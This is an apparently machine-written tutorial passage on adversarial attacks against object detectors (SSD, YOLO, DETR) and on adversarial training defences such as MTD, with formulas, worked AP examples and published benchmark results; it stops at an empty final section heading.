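# Adversarial training of object detectors

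## What an object detector predicts and how adversarial training works

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of objects, each with a class name ("dog", "bus"), a box around it and a confidence score. Cars use detectors to find pedestrians and road signs, and video surveillance uses them to find people. Like image classifiers, the simpler networks that give one label to a whole picture, detectors fail on adversarial examples, which are images whose pixels someone has changed slightly to make the network go wrong. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang (2019) report that their ordinary detector scored about 72% on unaltered photographs, but only about 4% once an attacker could change every pixel value by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

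Adversarial training is the usual defense against adversarial attacks. During training, developers attack the network and fit it to the attacked images, which contain the kind of changes an attacker would make. Researchers developed the method for classifiers, and applying it to detectors requires knowing what a detector computes and in what order.

### One image through a detector

*SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector that is a convenient example because much of the work on robust detection uses it. The paper illustrates the detector with a photograph of a cat and a dog. Suppose the photograph measures 300 × 300 pixels.

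The photograph first goes into the backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features. For SSD, Liu and colleagues used VGG-16, a network already trained to classify images, and removed its classifying layers. Most detectors start from a pre-trained backbone because far more images have a single label than have a box around every object. The backbone produces a feature map, a coarse grid whose cells each hold a few hundred numbers about one region of the image. SSD adds layers that shrink this grid step by step until a single cell covers the whole image. It makes predictions from six of the grids, using the finer ones to detect small objects and the coarser ones to detect large objects.

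The head turns features into classes and boxes. In SSD it works from default boxes, which other detectors call anchors: four or six boxes of fixed size and shape at every cell of every grid, 8,732 in total. For each of these candidates the head outputs a score for every class, with "background" as one of the classes, and four numbers that shift and stretch the default box until it fits the object. If the default box has its centre at horizontal position $d^{cx}$ and has width $d^{w}$, and the object's true box has centre $g^{cx}$ and width $g^{w}$, the correct horizontal outputs are

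$$\hat g^{cx} = \frac{g^{cx}-d^{cx}}{d^{w}}, \qquad \hat g^{w} = \log\frac{g^{w}}{d^{w}}.$$

If a default box is 100 pixels wide and a dog is 120 pixels wide, with its center 10 pixels to the right of the box's center, the horizontal outputs are 0.1 for position and 0.18 for width. The vertical outputs work the same way.

Training compares each candidate with a correct answer, but the photograph has only two labelled boxes. A matching step therefore decides which candidates belong to which object, using intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Shifting one of two identical squares sideways by 5 pixels lowers their IoU to 0.90 if they are 100 pixels wide and to 0.33 if they are 10 pixels wide. SSD matches each labelled box to the default box with the highest IoU,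 and then to any other default box whose IoU with it exceeds 0.5. In the illustration, two default boxes match the cat and one, on a coarser grid, matches the dog. The rest count as background. Because there are so many background candidates, Liu and colleagues trained on only those the network got most wrong, using at most three for each matched candidate.

The detection loss, the number that training drives down, then has two parts:

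$$L_{\text{det}} = L_{\text{cls}} + L_{\text{reg}}.$$

The classification loss $L_{\text{cls}}$ is large when a candidate gives its correct class a low probability. The box-regression loss $L_{\text{reg}}$ grows with the distance between the four predicted numbers and the correct ones. Background candidates have no box to fit, so they contribute only to $L_{\text{cls}}$. Some detectors add an objectness term, which scores whether a candidate contains any object. The two main terms are usually weighted, and the exact weights seem to matter little on clean images. Ren, He and colleagues (2015) varied the weight of the box term from 0.1 to 100 in *Faster R-CNN*, and accuracy stayed between 67.2% and 69.9%.

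At test time there are no labels, and several candidates usually have high scores for the same dog. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, then repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. SSD discards candidates with a confidence below 0.01, runs NMS with an IoU threshold of 0.45, and keeps the top 200 detections.

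Training leaves out this final pruning because the loss compares raw candidates directly with the labels. This matters for attacks because, as Zhang and Wang point out, NMS uses class scores and box positions jointly, so an error in either can corrupt the result for the other at test time. For example, a badly placed box with an inflated score can make NMS delete a well-placed neighbour.

### Two-stage, one-stage and transformer detectors

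Detectors differ mainly in where their candidates come from. Faster R-CNN has two stages. The first places nine anchors at each position of the feature map, roughly 20,000 for a 1000 × 600 pixel image, then scores each anchor for the presence of any object and adjusts its box. A few hundred of the highest-scoring proposals go on to the second stage, which predicts the class and adjusts the box again. Faster R-CNN also runs NMS between the stages, with an overlap threshold of 0.7, even during training.

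One-stage detectors such as SSD skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes in a single pass. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, which divided the image into a 7 × 7 grid and had each cell predict two boxes, 98 in total. The cell that contains an object's centre has to detect it. FCOS, a later one-stage design, has no anchors. Each location on the feature map directly predicts a box and a "centerness" score, which estimates whether the location is near the middle of an object.

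DETR (detection transformer) also removes the final NMS. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, gave it a fixed number of prediction slots, well above the number of objects in a typical image, and a transformer that lets each slot's prediction depend on all the others. During training, an algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing between slots and labelled objects with the best overall match, and unpaired slots must output "no object". A second slot that predicts the same dog therefore counts as an error, so the network learns not to produce duplicates. The first DETR did better than Faster R-CNN on large objects but worse on small ones.

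These designs are between six and eleven years old, but research on robustness still builds on them. *LipSSD* (July 2026) constrains SSD to make it harder to attack, then tests whether the result also holds for FCOS.

### Scoring a detector

A detector can miss objects, report ones that aren't there, or find them but draw the box badly. Accuracy alone doesn't capture all of these errors, so the field uses average precision (AP). Suppose a test set contains four labelled dogs and the detector reports five. We sort the reports by confidence and count one as correct if its box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with a dog that no earlier report has matched. As we go down the list, precision is the share of reports so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the four dogs found so far.

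| Rank | Confidence | IoU with a dog | Correct at 0.5? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.38 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.63 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.00 (a cushion) | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where the precision at each level of recall is the best one available at that level or beyond. Here it is 1.00 for the first half of the recall axis, 0.75 for the next quarter, and 0 for the last quarter, because the detector never finds the fourth dog. That gives 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. (Benchmarks sample the curve at slightly different points, which shifts the figure a little.)

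This is AP50, the average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.75, the fourth report counts as an error because its box is too loose, and AP75 is 0.50. COCO AP averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so the tightest boxes raise it most. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes.

Most of the results come from two datasets, PASCAL VOC and COCO. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, including people, cars, cats, chairs and potted plants. Researchers usually train on about 16,500 images from its 2007 and 2012 editions and test on 4,952 from 2007. COCO is larger and harder. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) introduced it with 328,000 images containing 2.5 million labelled objects of 91 types, 80 of which are used in the detection benchmark. The 2017 edition has 118,000 training images with an average of about seven objects each, though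 one image has 63.

Scores are not comparable across the two datasets or across thresholds. The larger version of SSD, which takes 512 × 512 pixel images, reached 76.8% on VOC at the 0.5 threshold. The same design, trained and tested on COCO, had an AP50 of 46.5%, an AP75 of 27.8% and a COCO AP of 26.8%.

### Adversarial examples and how to make them

To study attacks one has to say how much the attacker may change. The usual rule bounds every pixel value separately. If $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ the change, the attacker must keep

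$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A common choice is $\varepsilon = 8$ on the scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. Zhang and Wang describe changes of that size as noticeable but not severe. (Adversarial patches follow another rule: the attacker may change pixels without limit, but only inside a confined region.)

Within the budget, the attacker looks for the $\delta$ that raises the network's loss the most. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, how fast the loss rises as each pixel value goes up. For small changes the loss rises by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. Since the bound applies to each pixel on its own, the best choice is to move every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

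$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

The predicted rise is then $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. A colour image of 300 × 300 pixels has 270,000 values, so many tiny contributions add up to a large rise. This is the simplest explanation of why changes that people barely notice can do so much damage.

FGSM relies on the loss being close to a straight slope over the whole distance $\varepsilon$, which it often isn't. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

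$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(f_\theta(x_t), y))\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $y$ is the correct label and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and to the range from 0 to 255. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) used 20 steps with $\alpha = \varepsilon/4$. With $\varepsilon = 8$, a pixel reaches its limit after four steps in the same direction, and the other sixteen steps allow it to change direction as the gradient changes.

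### Training against the attack

For a classifier, adversarial training is a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part is the attack, which looks for the permitted change to each image that most increases the loss under the current weights. The outer part is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on these changed images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with a few steps of FGSM or PGD. In practice, the trainer attacks a batch of images, updates the weights on the attacked versions, and computes a fresh attack for the next batch because the weights have changed. A network trained only on weak attacks may still fail against a stronger one.

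The version for detectors puts the detection loss in place of the classifier's loss, and a set of labelled objects, each with a class $y_k$ and a box $b_k$, in place of the single label:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L_{\text{cls}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\{y_k,b_k\}\big) + L_{\text{reg}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\{y_k,b_k\}\big)\Big].$$

This is plain adversarial training, the baseline for more elaborate methods. Zhang and Wang treat a classifier as a special case of a detector, in which each image has one label and one box that covers the whole image. The optimisation problems for the two differ more than their similar formulas suggest.

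All the objects in an image share the same pixels and a single perturbation $\delta$. Each candidate also depends on far more of the image than its own box. In Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone, each position of the proposal stage depends on a window 228 pixels wide. The gradient at one pixel therefore combines contributions from several objects, and a change that hurts the detection of one object may help the detection of another.

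In some detectors, the attack can also change the matching, meaning which prediction the loss compares with which object. YOLO assigns an object to whichever of a cell's predicted boxes currently overlaps it best, and DETR's pairing depends on the predicted classes and boxes, so altering the image can change either detector's matching partway through the attack. SSD matches default boxes to labels by geometry alone, so altered pixels don't affect its matching.

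For a detector, the maximisation involves two kinds of loss, one for the class scores and one for the boxes. An attacker can try to raise their sum or concentrate on one of them, and whoever trains the detector has the same choice when making training images. The change to an image that most damages the class scores may not be the one that most displaces the boxes.

The last difference is that the attacker raises the detector's loss, while the benchmark reports average precision. In a classifier, loss and accuracy are closely tied. With 20 classes, once the loss on an image exceeds log 20, or about 3, the correct class has a probability below 1 in 20, so some other class has a higher one and the answer is wrong. The detection loss has no such link to average precision. Redmon and colleagues wrote in 2015, about ordinary training, that YOLO's loss "does not perfectly align with our goal of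 maximizing average precision".

The five reports in the table show how loosely the loss and AP50 are connected. An attack could keep raising the loss on the fourth dog, which the detector had already missed, and AP50 would stay at 0.69. Or it could raise the cushion's confidence from 0.40 to 0.99 and leave the other four reports unchanged. The cushion would then move to the top of the list, precision would fall at the reports it overtook, and AP50 would drop to 0.48 even though no box had moved.

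## Attacks on the class prediction and attacks on the box position

An attacker can raise the whole detection loss or only one of its terms. This choice affects which errors the detector makes and how much of the damage the benchmark score reflects.

### Which loss to maximise

A classification attack looks for the permitted change that most increases the classification loss alone, and a regression attack does the same for the box-regression loss:

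$$\delta_{\text{cls}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L_{\text{cls}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\{y_k,b_k\}\big), \qquad \delta_{\text{reg}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L_{\text{reg}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\{y_k,b_k\}\big).$$

Both can use the PGD steps of the previous section and differ only in which gradient they follow. Neither holds the other output still. While a classification attack works on the class scores, the boxes drift wherever the altered pixels happen to send them. An attack on the summed loss follows the gradient of $L_{\text{cls}}+L_{\text{reg}}$, and plain adversarial training uses this one. (A further variant weights each object by how common its class is in the image.)

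Another target in YOLO detectors is the separate objectness score they output for every predicted box. Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, attacked that score on its own in YOLOv4. The objectness loss has one part for predicted boxes that contain an object and another for those that don't. Increasing this loss lowers the scores of the first group and raises those of the second, so the detector misses real cars and reports objects on empty road. Choi and Tian compared four attacks on two driving datasets, KITTI with three classes and a subset of COCO with eight. Each attack took ten PGD steps with ε = 8, and they reported the results as mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

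| Loss the attack maximises | KITTI | COCO traffic subset |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.1 | 66.1 |
| Box regression | 69.4 | 62.9 |
| Classification | 70.5 | 62.5 |
| Sum of all three | 24.6 | 19.2 |
| Objectness | 24.3 | 19.0 |

The classification attack seems to do little harm to YOLOv4, but when Zhang and Wang ran one on SSD with the same budget, mAP on PASCAL VOC fell from 72.1% to 1.5%. Part of the reason is probably that the two detectors define classification loss differently. SSD treats "background" as a class, so raising $L_{\text{cls}}$ can make it label a dog as background or a patch of wall as a dog. YOLOv4 computes its classification loss only on boxes that contain an object and uses objectness to determine whether an object is present. A classification attack on SSD therefore has roughly the same effect as separate attacks on classification and objectness in YOLOv4. The datasets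 also differ, and a detector with three classes has few wrong labels it can assign.

The objectness attack did slightly better than the attack on the sum, even though the sum includes objectness. The gap was under half a point after ten steps, but wider with a single FGSM step on KITTI, where the attacks lowered the score by 27.3 and 22.0 points respectively. Each pixel value can move in only one direction, so where the class or box term opposes objectness and outweighs it, the pixel moves in a direction that is less effective against objectness, the term that matters most to the score.

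### The early attacks, and how DAG and RAP work

Zhang and Wang sorted the attacks that existed by 2018 according to the loss each uses. They also separated targeted attacks, which push an output towards a chosen wrong answer, from untargeted ones, which only push it away from the right answer. Five of the attacks cover the main combinations. DAG and RAP alter the whole image. ShapeShifter is a physical attack on Faster R-CNN that keeps working as the viewpoint changes. DPatch places an adversarial patch in the image, and BPatch places patches on the background.

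| Attack | Classification loss | Box-regression loss |
|---|---|---|
| ShapeShifter | towards a chosen class | not used |
| DAG | away from the right class and towards a wrong one | not used |
| DPatch | towards a chosen class | towards a chosen box |
| RAP | away from the right class | towards chosen offsets |
| BPatch | away from the right class | away from the right box |

DAG stands for Dense Adversary Generation. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, started from the observation that a two-stage detector classifies each of its proposals separately, so an attacker can treat one image as hundreds of small classification problems. For each image, DAG draws a random rule that swaps every class for a different one, say dog for bus and person for chair. If proposal $n$ has the correct class $l_n$ and the assigned wrong class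 $l'_n$, and $s_c(x,n)$ is the detector's raw score for class $c$ on that proposal, the attack minimises

$$\sum_{n\in\mathcal{T}} \big[s_{l_n}(x,n) - s_{l'_n}(x,n)\big].$$

At every step, DAG recomputes the set $\mathcal{T}$ of proposals that the detector still classifies correctly, so the remaining steps concentrate on those. This avoids some of the waste described in the previous section, where an attack on the ordinary loss can keep raising the loss for an object the detector has already missed. The original version has no fixed budget ε. Each step moves the most affected pixel value by 0.5, and the attack stops when every proposal is misclassified or after 150 steps. On Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone, it took 41 steps on average.

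Altering an image also changes the detector's proposals, a problem that doesn't arise with classifiers, and the detector may classify the new proposals correctly even though the attack fooled it on the old ones. Xie and colleagues therefore attacked far more proposals than the detector would normally keep. They raised the overlap threshold of the NMS between the two stages from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals from around 300 to around 3,000. With this many, almost any new proposal lies within a few pixels of one that the attack has already covered. The attack reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN trained on VOC 2007 from 69.1% to 5.9%. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbation, mAP returned to 68.7%, so the damage depends on the pattern of the noise and hardly at all on the amount.

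RAP (robust adversarial perturbation) also targets two-stage detectors, but it attacks the first stage. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, reasoned that many detectors share a few standard proposal networks, and that a detector with no good proposals has nothing to classify. For each proposal $j$ with score $s_j$ and predicted offsets $\Delta x_j, \Delta y_j, \Delta w_j, \Delta h_j$, the attack minimises

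$$\sum_j z_j \log s_j + \sum_j z_j\big[(\Delta x_j-\tau)^2+(\Delta y_j-\tau)^2+(\Delta w_j-\tau)^2+(\Delta h_j-\tau)^2\big].$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 for proposals that have a score above 0.4 and an IoU above 0.1 with some object, and 0 for the rest. The first sum lowers the scores of these proposals, so that the detector discards them. The second sum is a targeted regression attack that pulls all four offsets towards $\tau$, which Li, Tian and colleagues set to 100,000.

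The target $\tau$ is far larger than any offset a detector would predict. In SSD's units an offset of 0.1 moves a box by a tenth of its width, and Faster R-CNN's offsets work in much the same way. The target only sets a direction, because the gradient of $(\Delta x_j-\tau)^2$ is close to $-2\tau\nabla\Delta x_j$ whatever the current offset is. Every proposal therefore gets the same push to the right, downwards and outwards. Taken literally, these numbers also mean that the box term should dominate the score term, since the two have equal weight and the box term's gradient carries a factor of about 200,000. RAP may therefore be closer to a pure regression attack than its place in Zhang and Wang's table suggests.

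Li, Tian and colleagues limited the perturbation's overall noise level rather than the change to each pixel. Zhang and Wang estimate that this limit roughly corresponds to ε = 8. On 3,000 COCO images, the attack reduced the mAP of a VGG-16 Faster R-CNN from 59.2% to 5.1% at an IoU of 0.5, and from 47.3% to 3.1% at an IoU of 0.7. Random noise lowered mAP by less than one point. The attack also partly transferred to R-FCN, which was not used to make the perturbations. Adding up perturbations made for five different proposal networks lowered R-FCN's mAP from 60.1% to 47.0% at an IoU of 0.5, and from 50.0% to 35.9% at an IoU of 0.7.

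### What goes wrong in the image

Zhang and Wang describe three visible kinds of failure. The detector may mislabel an object whose box is still roughly right, miss an object, or invent one. Their example photographs show all three at ε = 2. The detector mislabeled a dining table, missed a horse and a person, and invented a chair that did not line up with any object in the scene. At ε = 8 it also invented a potted plant.

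These failures affect average precision differently. A wrong label counts against two classes. If the detector labels a dog as a horse, the dog class loses a correct detection and the horse class gains a false one. A missed object lowers recall in one class. An invented object, like the cushion in the earlier example, lowers precision, and it reduces average precision more when its confidence is higher.

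A detector can also fail by misplacing a box, which is easy to overlook in a picture. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2021) shows examples of attacks on the class prediction and on the box position, both made with small patches. In the classification attacks, the detector labelled a person a "teddy bear" with 64% confidence and a car a "bus" with 91%. In the regression attack, the detector still found the car, but the predicted box had an IoU of only 40.63% with the correct one. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, that box counts as a false positive and the car counts as missed.

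Attacks on the class prediction seem to cause fewer misclassifications than other detection errors. Li, Chen and Hu analyzed the errors of three detectors under a classification attack and found that most were missed objects or background mistaken for objects. This fits the results on YOLOv4, where the weak point was predicting whether an object was present.

### Each attack also damages the other task

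Neither DAG nor ShapeShifter uses the box-regression loss, but an attack on either the predicted class or the box position can degrade both. Zhang and Wang tested this on a detector they had trained only on clean images. For candidates whose default boxes had an IoU above 0.5 with a labelled object, they measured the class accuracy and the average IoU between the predicted and true boxes. They then attacked the images in a single step with ε = 8, once through the classification loss and once through the regression loss. Each attack lowered both the class accuracy and the average IoU.

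Two explanations have been proposed for why an attack on one task also harms the other. The first is that both tasks use features from the same backbone, so pixel changes that corrupt those features for one task also corrupt them for the other. The second is that NMS uses both the class scores and the box positions to decide which boxes to keep. A classification attack can lower the score of the best-placed box, so that NMS keeps a worse one. A regression attack can push two boxes for the same dog apart. If the boxes are the same size, 100 pixels wide, and end up offset horizontally by 40 pixels, their IoU is 0.43. This is just below SSD's threshold of 0.45, so NMS keeps both, and at least one is a false positive.

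Zhang and Wang measured everything before NMS, so pruning can't account for the damage in that experiment, and the shared features are the natural explanation. DAG's transfer results also support this explanation, because sharing a backbone mattered more than sharing a task. Xie and colleagues made perturbations for a segmentation network, which labels every pixel and draws no boxes, and tried them on a Faster R-CNN with the same kind of backbone. Its mAP fell from 68.9% to 56.3%. Perturbations made for another Faster R-CNN with a different backbone only reduced it to 66.6%.

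The coupling varies in strength. On YOLOv4, attacking either classification or box regression lowers accuracy by less than 11 points even at ε = 8, so neither attack can have done much harm to the objectness scores, which come from the same backbone. Choi and Tian suggest that classification and localization depend on objectness more than objectness depends on them. The gradients of the classification and localization losses also agree only partly, which causes problems when training includes both.

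If an attack moves only some of the boxes predicted on an object, NMS may still keep an accurate one. Zhu and colleagues point out that attacking only the highest-scoring box is unstable, because a different box can score highest after each step. Attacking all the boxes equally wastes effort, because most are inaccurate to begin with. They therefore weight each box by its IoU with the object, so that the attack focuses mostly on the boxes most likely to be right.

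### Why a regression attack looks weak at AP50

Regression attacks vary widely in their effect on detectors with no defence. Zhang and Wang's attack reduced the ordinary SSD's mAP to 0.0%, while Choi and Tian's lowered YOLOv4's by only 10.7 points on KITTI. Against adversarially trained detectors, regression attacks usually appear much milder than classification attacks, partly because of the metric.

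Take a correct box and a predicted box, both squares with sides of 100 pixels, and slide the prediction sideways by $d$ pixels. They still share an area of $100(100-d)$ and together cover $100(100+d)$, so

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{100-d}{100+d}.$$

A shift of 33 pixels gives an IoU of 67/133, or 0.504, so a box that is off by a third of its width still counts as correct under AP50. At a threshold of 0.75, the largest whole-pixel shift that still passes is 14, since 86/114 is 0.754. Other errors have similar limits, and the last column below is for a prediction with the right centre that is too large in both width and height.

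| IoU threshold | Largest sideways shift | Largest shift both sideways and down | Largest excess in width and height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 pixels | 18 pixels each way | 41% |
| 0.75 | 14 pixels | 7 pixels each way | 15% |
| 0.95 | 2 pixels | 1 pixel each way | 2.6% |

The loss in a regression attack does not depend on these thresholds. Suppose an image contains four dogs, each 100 pixels wide and with a perfect box, and the regression loss adds up the distances that the boxes move. Shifting all four boxes by 30 pixels adds 120 to the loss and does not change AP50. Shifting one box by 40 pixels adds 40, but that dog then counts as missed at AP50. An attacker who maximises the loss prefers the first option, which would make all four dogs count as missed at AP75.

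Adversarial training makes this mismatch more visible. If the training limits how far an attack can push each box but doesn't stop the attack from moving it, many boxes will count as correct under AP50 but not under AP75. This can be checked against the results of Li, Chen and Hu, who attacked an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone on COCO, using 20 PGD steps and ε = 4.

| Images | AP50 | AP75 | COCO AP |
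|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 49.3 | 31.6 | 29.9 |
| Regression attack | 40.5 | 17.0 | 19.7 |
| Classification attack | 25.5 | 15.1 | 14.8 |

The regression attack removes 18% of the clean score at AP50 and 46% at AP75, while the classification attack removes 48% and 52%. The gap between the two attacks shrinks from 15 AP points to about two, as expected if the regression attack leaves most objects detected but in boxes too loose for the stricter threshold. The classification attack removes about half of the score at either threshold, as expected from an attack that mainly makes the detector miss objects or report false ones.

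AP50 therefore greatly understates what a regression attack does to this detector. The classification attack is still stronger in every column, and it is more dangerous wherever finding the object matters more than outlining it. The contrast is fainter in the other two detectors that Li, Chen and Hu attacked. RAP shows a smaller effect of the same kind. On R-FCN, it removed 22% of the score at an IoU of 0.5 and 28% at 0.7.

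### Attacks on suppression and on attention

Several newer attacks target particular parts of the detector instead of the detection loss. One group aims to slow down NMS. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), *Phantom Sponges* adds many phantom boxes while preserving the original detections, so that a drop in accuracy doesn't reveal the attack. Groundswell, which the same survey covers, places its phantom boxes in regions where they interfere least with real objects, and raises the number of candidate boxes entering NMS on the small detector YOLOv5s from 101 to about 19,000. Because NMS compares boxes in pairs, this raises the number of comparisons from about 5,000 to about 180 million if NMS removes no boxes.

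These attacks manipulate scores and box positions together. A phantom must score high enough to enter NMS and overlap the others too little for NMS to delete it. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), another survey, describes one loss term that lowers the IoU between pairs of candidates and another that shrinks the boxes, which also reduces overlap. *CP-FREEZER* (2025) applies the idea to vehicles that pool their sensor data to detect objects in 3D. Its loss raises the scores of boxes still below the threshold, discourages large boxes, and penalises implausible heights, because the software would discard a car that floats above the road.

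A detector without NMS, such as DETR, has no such step to overload, but a flood of false detections can still slow later stages. *TrackFlood* (2026) overloads the tracker, the program that links detections from one video frame to the next. In its tests on an embedded computer, the slowdown depended mainly on how many false detections the attack could produce, and less on the type of detection head. Capping the number of detections that reach the tracker limits the work but makes the tracker somewhat less useful. *TrackFlood* acknowledges that an attacker who knows the cap could try to give the false detections higher confidence than the real objects, which would then be left out.

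Researchers have also begun to attack transformer detectors. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) applied FGSM, PGD and another classifier attack to DETR without explicitly accounting for the box predictions. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) targets the attention weights that the encoder uses to relate parts of the image to one another, before the prediction slots query the result to locate and classify objects. The attack stays within a per-pixel budget and pushes the attention at the objects' positions towards a corrupted pattern, without using the detection loss. In the paper's comparison at equal budget, the strongest earlier attack left several objects detected, while the attention attack made the detections collapse.

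None of these attacks targets the matching between predictions and labelled objects, because a detector in use has no labels and performs no matching. Matching still affects how a classification or regression attack on DETR is computed, because it can change partway through the attack, as the previous section explained.

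## Conflict between the two losses during training

Plain adversarial training creates its training images by attacking the sum of the classification and box-regression losses. Zhang and Wang argued that this wastes part of the attack, because increasing the two losses often requires opposite changes to the same pixel. They proposed attacking each loss separately and training on whichever image does more damage. Their method, MTD (multi-task domain), did clearly better than plain adversarial training in their own tests, though their explanation for this is harder to defend than the result.

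### The argument for separate attacks

The argument has four steps:

1. On a given image, the pixel gradients of the two losses differ in size and direction.
2. An attack that follows the sum of the two gradients is therefore weaker than it could be.
3. Training on weaker attacks gives a less robust detector.
4. So the trainer should attack each loss on its own and train on the image with the higher total loss.

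Zhang and Wang state the first and last steps outright. The middle two are implicit in what they call interference between the tasks.

Zhang and Wang plotted the gradients of the two losses against each other, value by value, to show that they differ. The points do not follow the diagonal, which they would follow if the gradients agreed, and the two gradients cover different ranges of values. The researchers then attacked a single clean image many times from random starting points, using one loss or the other, and mapped the resulting images with t-SNE, which projects high-dimensional data onto a plane. The two groups of images overlapped only partly.

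This shows that the gradients are not aligned, but not that they are opposed. They are opposed only if raising one loss lowers the other. If they are at right angles, a small step along one leaves the other loss roughly unchanged. Zhang and Wang also found that each one-step attack harmed the other task, as the previous section described, which suggests that the gradients agree somewhat on balance. The conflict is probably confined to some of the pixels.

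### MTD step by step

MTD changes the set of images that the attacker may choose from:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\bar x\,\in\,S_{\text{cls}}\cup S_{\text{reg}}} L_{\text{det}}\big(f_\theta(\bar x),\{y_k,b_k\}\big)\Big].$$

$S_{\text{cls}}$ contains the images within the budget that maximise the classification loss, and $S_{\text{reg}}$ contains those that maximise the box-regression loss. In practice, the trainer approximates each set with one image, made in a single FGSM step. For every image in a batch, the algorithm does the following:

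1. It adds random noise within the budget ε.
2. It computes the gradient of the classification loss at the noisy image, moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises this loss, and clips the result to within ε of the original.
3. It returns to the same noisy image and does the same with the box-regression loss.
4. It runs the detector on both attacked images and keeps the one with the higher total detection loss.
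5. It updates the weights to lower the total detection loss on that image.

The separation applies only to the attack, since the weight update always uses the full loss. Each image needs two attack gradients instead of one, plus the comparison. (Det-AdvProp, a later method that aims at better accuracy on clean images, uses the same selection rule.)

### Results on PASCAL VOC

Zhang and Wang trained SSD from scratch in five ways and tested each version at ε = 8. The scores are mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

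| Training images | Clean | Classification attack | Regression attack | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Classification attacks | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Regression attacks | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |
| Attacks on the summed loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |

MTD beats training on the summed loss in every column, by 10.8 points under the classification attack and 4.7 under the regression attack. It also beats both single-loss versions almost everywhere. However, Li and colleagues later found with stronger attacks that MTD's reported robustness was overestimated. Zhang and Wang also argue that trainers can't know in advance which single loss would work better, and that with MTD they don't have to guess.

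Training on the summed attack lowers clean accuracy the most, by 33.4 points against 24.1 for MTD. This fits poorly with the explanation that the summed attack is simply too weak, because training on a weak attack should resemble ordinary training more closely and lower clean accuracy less. Much of MTD's lead over summed-loss training therefore comes from its higher accuracy on clean images. Under the regression attack, the summed-loss detector keeps 70% of its clean score and MTD keeps 66%. Under the classification attack, MTD keeps more, 61% against 47%.

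A difference in gradient size doesn't explain the table either. If one loss's gradient were much larger than the other's at most pixels, attacking the sum would be nearly the same as attacking that loss alone, and the summed-loss detector should score about as well as one of the single-loss detectors. It scores well below the classification-trained detector in four of the five columns, and 13 points below the regression-trained detector on clean images.

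Each single-loss detector withstood attacks on the other loss better than the detector trained against those attacks. The margin was small for classification attacks (23.7% against 21.8%) and wider for regression attacks. One possible reason is that a detector can learn to resist the particular single-step attack used in training without resisting a longer attack on the same loss, but Zhang and Wang did not test this.

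Other training choices can matter as much as the choice of loss. In *LipSSD*, a re-implementation of MTD on SSD scored 46.6% on clean VOC images and 7.5% under a classification attack. A version without batch normalization, which rescales features using statistics of the current batch, scored 64.1% and 16.8%. These attacks limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, so the scores under attack are not comparable with those above. The 17.5-point difference on clean images is nearly twice the gap between MTD and summed-loss training in Zhang and Wang's table. The paper has no summed-loss baseline, so it does not show whether MTD would keep its lead without batch normalization.

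### Whether the summed attack is really weaker

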